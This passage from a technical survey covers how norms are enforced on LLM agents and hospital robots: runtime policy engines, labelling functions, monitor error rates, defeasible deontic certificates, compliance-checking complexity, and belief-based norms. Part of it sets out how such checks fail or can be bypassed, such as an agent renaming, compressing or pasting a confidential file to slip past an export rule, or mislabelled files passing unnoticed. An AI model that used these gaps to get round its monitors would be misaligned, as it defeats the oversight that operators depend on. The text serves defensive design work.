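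Checking the plan in advance helps more. *Soteria* (2026) has the model write a complete plan, then uses an automated verifier to test whether every possible run of it satisfies the policy. With a suitable policy, it would reject a plan that exports the file and omits the notification before any data left the company. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an engine for in-car assistants that predicts the car's state after the proposed actions. The engine works out which further actions the policy requires and returns them ready to execute, so the model only has to copy them.

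Neither method can determine in advance whether the officer will receive the message. *PolicyGuide* (2026) gives a similar case from telephone customer service, where an agent must check after a payment that the bill is marked as paid. No check before the payment can enforce this. AgenticRei doesn't enforce it either, since its manager only tracks the deadline and raises an alarm. For E3, the simplest solution is probably to have the export tool send the notification, so that the duty doesn't depend on the model. That would turn the norm into an ordinary software requirement, but it works only for duties that a program can perform.

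Another limitation concerns contrary-to-duty rules, because the obligations in Joshi and colleagues' examples are attached to permitted actions. If R3 were attached to R4's permission in this way, a robot that entered the isolation room on a doctor's order would have to disinfect itself, but one that got in without an order, perhaps because a porter carried it, would not. An engine that blocks forbidden calls makes violations rarer, but the company still needs rules for violations that happen in other ways.

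### From text and tool calls to propositions

All of these engines need a labelling function. For E1, this function has to decide whether the proposed action is an export and whether the file contains customer data. Identifying an export is easy if the agent has a dedicated export tool with named inputs, but much harder if the agent can type any command. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a policy against uploading a copy of a confidential file. The rule can track the copy exactly when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but it becomes an approximation with a general command line, because the function receives only a string of text. An agent could rename the file, compress it or paste its contents into an email.

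The ontology in step 3 settles the second question only if somebody has classified the file. Joshi and colleagues point out that a ban on a class automatically covers any subclass declared later, while a list of file types in an access-control rule needs an update for each new type. But if an employee saves customer names in a file called *misc* and nobody labels it, E1 doesn't apply. Whether the engine blocks the export then depends on whether another rule permits exporting unclassified files.

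Conditions that depend on free text are harder to check. Suppose a nurse types to the invented hospital's robot, "Could someone bring paracetamol to 12 when they get a minute?" A program has to decide whether this counts as a request under R5 and so starts the ten minutes. *Sapien* lets a policy author write such a condition in English and gives a language model the narrow task of evaluating it, so the check again relies on a model's judgment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* instead treats rules about the meaning of free text as beyond what its monitors can check.

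*NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from tool results and user messages, never from the model's own claims. A robot therefore cannot establish *d* for R4 by writing "a doctor has ordered me in". A user can still be mistaken or lie, so a hospital would do better to take *d* from the log of signed orders.

Published error rates cover only parts of this problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10.0% of valid ones. A version that abstains when unsure rejected 7.0% of valid ones. These figures concern whether a command is well formed, and a well-formed command can still export customer data. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a correctly written refund call that a monitor should block because the customer hasn't yet returned the goods.

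*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when models translate rules and plans into temporal logic, their formulas are grammatically correct more than 90% of the time. No study in the survey reports a rate of errors in meaning below 10% when the range of tasks is open. DeonticBench gives some idea of where such errors arise. Dou, Brena and colleagues examined the hard cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt when writing programs. In the tax computations, 42% to 52% of the errors came from applying the right rule to wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status. In housing law, more than 90% came from choosing the wrong rule or misreading the right one. These percentages are shares of the failures, not overall error rates.

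Joshi and colleagues report no error rate for their extractor, but even a small one could matter. Suppose 1% of the invented company's customer files are mislabeled as ordinary, and another rule permits the export of ordinary files. If the agent tries to export 500 customer files without a waiver, about five will get through. The engine will have applied its rules correctly, and the log will list these as permitted exports of ordinary data. To find them, someone would have to open a sample of the exported files and compare their contents with the labels.

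## What a certificate of norm compliance proves and what it takes on trust

A hospital could forbid its robot to act until a program has proved that the act is permitted. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes this rule for robots in places where a wrong act could kill someone. It argues that there are only two ways to establish trust in software. Engineers can test it on many cases, but it may pass every test and still fail on the next one. Or they can prove that it will behave as expected, which rules out such failures as long as the premises of the proof are true.

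The proof would need three sets of premises. The first is the ethical code, written in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The second contains general truths, for example that the relation "later than" is transitive. The third describes the particular hospital, including its floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues also want people to be able to read the proofs, so they prefer natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue, to methods that suit theorem provers but that few people can follow.

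If the program reaches no verdict, the robot stops and asks people what to do. Stopping has a drawback under R5 of the invented rules, because the ten minutes keep running while the staff confer. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle situations where somebody has already violated an obligation, and give Chisholm's paradox as the example. They also advise against using robots in life-or-death situations where experts can't state the governing principles in clear English.

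The standard "provably permitted" can also be too strict. None of the invented rules permits the robot to enter room 12, so a robot that needed a permissive rule for each movement would stay at its charger. The hospital could instead accept a proof that no prohibition applies. This requires a logic in which a program can prove that something is unprovable, since failing to find a proof might only mean that the search stopped too soon. Defeasible logic is one such logic. In the version that Maher describes in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, a derivation can contain the line "*q* is not provable", which has its own conditions for being derived. But the logic can't prove every such fact. If the only rule about *p* is "if *p*, then *p*", then *p* is unprovable, but the logic can't prove that it is unprovable because it doesn't detect loops.

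### A certificate for the robot at the door

A certificate is a record that a simple, trusted program can check to confirm a claim about a system. The program that finds the proof can be large and full of errors, because the checker rejects a faulty proof.

Suppose that the isolation room has requested medicine, no doctor has given an order, and the hospital has now ranked R1 above R5. The robot waits outside. With *i* for "the isolation room has requested medicine", a certificate that the robot is where it ought to be could start like this:

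Rules, version 7:

R1: ⇒O ¬e

R4: d ⇒P e

R5: i ⇒O e

Priorities: R4 > R1, R1 > R5

Facts at 10:42: i, ¬e

R5 appears here without its time limit and only as it applies to this room, where the robot can't deliver unless it enters. The derivation uses the proof conditions given earlier for defeasible deontic logic.

1. *d* is not provable. It is not among the facts, and no rule has it as a conclusion.
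2. No fact states an obligation or permission concerning *e*.
3. R1 is an obligation rule for ¬e. It has no conditions, so it is applicable.
4. R4 opposes R1. It fails because its condition, *d*, is not provable (line 1).
5. R5 opposes R1. Its condition, *i*, is a fact, so R5 is applicable, but it fails because R1 is superior to it.
6. No other rule has *e* as its conclusion.
7. Therefore O¬e. The robot ought to be out.
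8. ¬e is among the facts, so the robot is out, as it ought to be.

The checker can confirm most of these lines by looking up one or two entries, but for line 6 it has to search the whole rule file for rules that conclude *e*. Without that search, somebody could delete R4 from the certificate and the rest would still look correct. A proof in classical logic doesn't need this search, because it only has to list the premises it uses.

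Line 8 is necessary because a proof that the robot ought to stay out doesn't show that it stays out. In their example of the two robots that could end life support or delay pain medication, Bringsjord and colleagues instead assume in their proof that the robots do whatever they are strictly obliged to do. A certificate based on comparing the duty with the log doesn't need such a premise, but the hospital can issue it only after the robot has acted.

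### A new fact

At 10:43 a doctor orders the robot in, and a nurse adds *d* to the facts. Lines 1 and 4 no longer hold. R4 is now applicable and no superior obligation rule defeats it, so the program can't derive O¬e. The certificate is void for 10:43, although no step in it was wrong.

The order lifts the ban and also makes entering obligatory. The request still stands, so R5 is applicable and supports entering. R1 opposes it, but R4 is superior to R1 and defeats it. The program therefore derives O e, meaning that the robot ought to enter. R5 doesn't have to defeat R1 itself, because another rule with the same conclusion can do so. Maher illustrates this with the platypus. Two rules support classifying it as a mammal, because it has fur and is a monotreme, and two oppose this, because it lays eggs and has a bill. No single rule defeats both its opponents, but each rule against "mammal" loses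 to one of the rules for it, so the logic concludes that the platypus is a mammal.

One fact has changed the robot's duty from staying out to entering. If the robot still relied on the 10:42 certificate, it would violate the doctor's order by leaving the patient waiting.

New facts can overturn a defeasible conclusion, so a certificate for one holds only relative to a stated set of facts and rules. The certificate has to include both, or identify them by version and time, and expire when either changes. A classical proof doesn't expire when someone adds a fact, because classical logic is monotonic.

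Having the certificate expire at every change would be wasteful on a busy ward, where new requests come in constantly. Maher points out that conflicts in defeasible logic are local, meaning that only rules for *q* and for ¬q can affect whether *q* is provable. The certificate for O¬e therefore depends on the rules about *e*, the priorities between them, their conditions, and any rules from which those conditions follow. A request from room 12 affects none of these, so the certificate could stay in force. A new rule that counts a text message from a doctor as an order would invalidate the certificate, because the rule's conclusion, *d*, is one of those conditions.

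An old certificate is still useful for an investigation. Suppose the staff learn that the doctor had already telephoned the order at 10:40. They should issue a second certificate for 10:42 with the corrected facts, and keep the first, which shows what information the program had at the time.

### The cost of a new proof and of checking every run

A robot that needs a new proof after each relevant change needs a fast program. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) states the problem that the program has to solve, which is to decide whether a given literal (a proposition or its negation) can be derived from a given defeasible theory by a given type of inference.

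Maher proves that, for propositional theories, a program can compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the number of symbols in the theory. When the program proves a condition, it deletes that condition from every rule, and when it shows that a condition is unprovable, it deletes every rule that needs it. A rule with no conditions left supports its conclusion. The program deletes each condition and each rule at most once, so doubling the size of the theory roughly doubles the running time. Similar questions in default logic are intractable even for very simple rules.

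The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only propositional theories. A rule about any room, any nurse and any medicine therefore needs a separate copy for each combination, so a hospital with 40 rooms, 60 nurses and 200 medicines would need 480,000 copies. The variant of defeasible logic in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* has linear complexity for propositional theories but exponential complexity for arbitrary ones. The program must also translate priorities and defeaters into ordinary rules before it starts deleting, which added a large constant factor to the running time in Maher's implementation. Maher's logic has no obligations or permissions, although Governatori and colleagues report linear complexity for the deontic version used in the certificate.

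These results concern what the rules imply in one situation. A hospital may also want a certificate that the robot will comply whatever happens on its round, which is much harder to obtain. Researchers have studied this problem for business processes, which specify the orders in which a company may carry out its tasks. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) defines the problem as follows.

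- A structured process consists of tasks in nested blocks. The tasks in a block run in sequence, or in parallel, or the company chooses one of them. Each task has a list of the literals that it makes true.
- A conditional obligation has a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. It is an achievement or a maintenance obligation.
- A process is *fully compliant* if every run meets every obligation, *partially compliant* if at least one run does, and *not compliant* if no run does.

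In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen prove that checking compliance is hard even for structured processes whose obligations are all conditional and have deadlines. One reason is the number of possible runs, since ten parallel tasks can occur in 3,628,800 orders.

Checking full compliance is coNP-complete in general. Non-compliance is easy to certify, because anyone can follow a single non-compliant run and see the violation. But no known kind of certificate for full compliance is always short enough to check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A hospital that asks for proof that every round will comply may therefore get a certificate that is too long to check.

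Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest show that a program can check full compliance in polynomial time if the process has no loops and each trigger, requirement and deadline is a single literal. R5 fits this format for a given room, with a request as the trigger, a delivery as the requirement and the end of the ten minutes as the deadline. R1 with its exception doesn't fit directly, because it requires "out, or a doctor's order in force", which combines two literals. The method also assumes that every open deadline falls at the last task. A hospital could check one round from charger to charger, but a request still undelivered at the end of the round would count as a violation even if the robot had eight minutes left.

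The hardness results concern the worst case. In *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues observe that real processes are usually simple enough for a program to try every run. They expect difficulties mainly where computing power is scarce. A program could probably check a delivery round with a few stops this way.

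### Testing the logic as well as the proof

The checker for the robot's certificate has the proof conditions of one logic built into it, so the hospital would need a new checker if it changed to another logic. LogiKEy, a framework by Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, avoids this by defining each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, whose formulas can refer to properties and functions as well as to individual things. Lawniczak used LogiKEy for her encodings of the proposed AI Act.

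In this approach, a proposition is a function that takes a possible world and returns "true" or "false". An encoder can then define O A as the function that returns "true" at a world *w* if A returns "true" at every world that is ideal relative to *w*. This is the usual semantics of SDL, written in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. To use a different deontic logic, the encoder replaces the definition of O, and the same proof assistant checks every step as before.

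LogiKEy has three layers. The first contains the logics, the second contains the rules of a particular law or ethical code, and the third applies them to particular cases. For the invented hospital, the layers would contain a definition of obligation, rules R1 to R5, and the situation at the door at 10:42.

Because the logic itself is a set of definitions, Isabelle's tools can test it. Theorem provers try to derive a contradiction, while a model finder looks for an example in which all the formulas are true, which would show they are consistent. Lawniczak encoded a contrary-to-duty obligation from Article 16 of the AI Act in two logics. A prover derived a contradiction from it in SDL, and the model finder confirmed that it was consistent in a logic with conditional obligations. A hospital could automate its test with R1, R2 and R3 in the same way.

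These tests don't always give an answer. When Lawniczak encoded the same article in a logic with explicit agents, the model finder ran out of time. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every question in it, although questions from simpler logics such as SDL can fall into a decidable part of it. Even when a test finds no fault, there may still be one, as the history of Carmo and Jones's logic illustrates. People also still have to judge whether the definition of obligation matches what the hospital means by "ought".

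### What no checker confirms

When the hospital accepts the robot's certificate, it takes five things on trust, including the definition of obligation. The checker would accept every line in each of the following cases.

| Taken on trust | Possible error | How the hospital could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | R4's encoding accepts an order from any doctor, but the ward meant the patient's own doctor | have a second person encode the rules and compare the verdicts |
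| Labelling function | two rooms are swapped on the robot's map, so the facts contain ¬e while the robot is in the isolation room | compare a sample of labels with what staff see |
| Completeness of the facts | a doctor telephoned an order and nobody logged it | ask the doctors about a sample of refused entries |
| Priorities | an encoder put R1 above R5 without asking the board | record who chose each priority and why |
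| Choice of logic | the duty to enter at 10:43 exists only if rules can work as a team | run the same case in a second logic |

In the last row, a logic without teams would require R5 to defeat R1 by itself. The doctor's order would then permit the robot to enter without obliging it to deliver the medicine. Both readings are reasonable, and the certificate can't show which one the hospital wants.

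Even trained coders encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently from one another, but encoding five rules is a much smaller job, and the hospital can review the result just once. The facts change every minute, so wrong labels and missing facts will probably cause more misleading certificates on the ward than a poor choice of logic, even though logicians have written far more about the logic.

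Missing facts are especially hard to find because an absence leaves no entry to inspect. Line 1 of the certificate depends on the absence of an order. The hospital could improve on this by having the nurse in charge confirm "no order in force" on the ward terminal. The certificate would then depend on a signed statement by someone likely to know, and an investigator could ask her about it, though she could still be wrong.

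### Compliance by belief and compliance in fact

The robot has access only to what its sensors and messages indicate, not to the facts themselves. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic in which an agent's beliefs can affect which norms apply. It can distinguish "do not move right if you believe a cyclist is there" from "do not move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". An agent with no belief about cyclists may move right under the first norm but not under the second.

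In Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. One norm requires the car to move right for the vehicle, with a penalty of 1 for breaking it. Another forbids moving right if a cyclist is there, with a penalty of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but has no belief about a cyclist. It assumes the worst about anything its beliefs leave open, so moving right could bring a penalty of 2, while staying in place brings 1. Staying is therefore the best decision given the car's beliefs. If there is no cyclist, moving right was actually the best decision, because it would have brought no penalty.

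They then reword the norms so that both refer to beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. Staying in place now breaks no norm, whether judged by the car's beliefs or by the facts. But the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car. The two verdicts now agree because the new wording changed what counts as a violation.

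Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two counts are equal for every available decision if the problem is *local* and *truthful*. It is local if the norms' conditions mention only the agent's beliefs and the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists and whether its content is true, except where the agent itself decides these. It is truthful if the agent has no false beliefs about anything outside its control. The proof also assumes that each decision is consistent with the rest of the description. For local problems, they translate the search for the best decision into a standard optimization problem, but have not yet implemented the translation or measured how well it scales.

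The invented hospital could give R1, with the exception in R4, a fact wording, "if there is no doctor's order, do not enter", or a belief wording, "if you do not believe there is a doctor's order, do not enter". The table counts violations in three cases.

| What happens | Fact wording, by belief | Fact wording, in fact | Belief wording, by belief | Belief wording, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
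| Someone forges an order, and the robot believes it and enters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A doctor's order never reaches the robot, which believes there is none but enters anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| There is no order, and the robot enters the isolation room because it believes this is room 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the belief wording, a robot that trusts every forged order has no recorded violations. That may be a fair judgment of its decisions, but the patient inside faces the same risk of infection as under the fact wording. The belief wording doesn't help with the third case, because the robot's false belief is about its own position, not about whether an order is genuine.

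A robot that has to prove beforehand that an act is permitted can only do so from its beliefs, so its certificates should be labeled as based on beliefs. The hospital can later issue a second certificate from the corrected log. If the norm is still worded in terms of facts, comparing the two certificates can help locate a fault. An entry that is a violation in fact but not according to the robot's beliefs suggests a fault in the order system or the map. An entry that is a violation according to the robot's beliefs suggests a fault in the program that chooses its actions.
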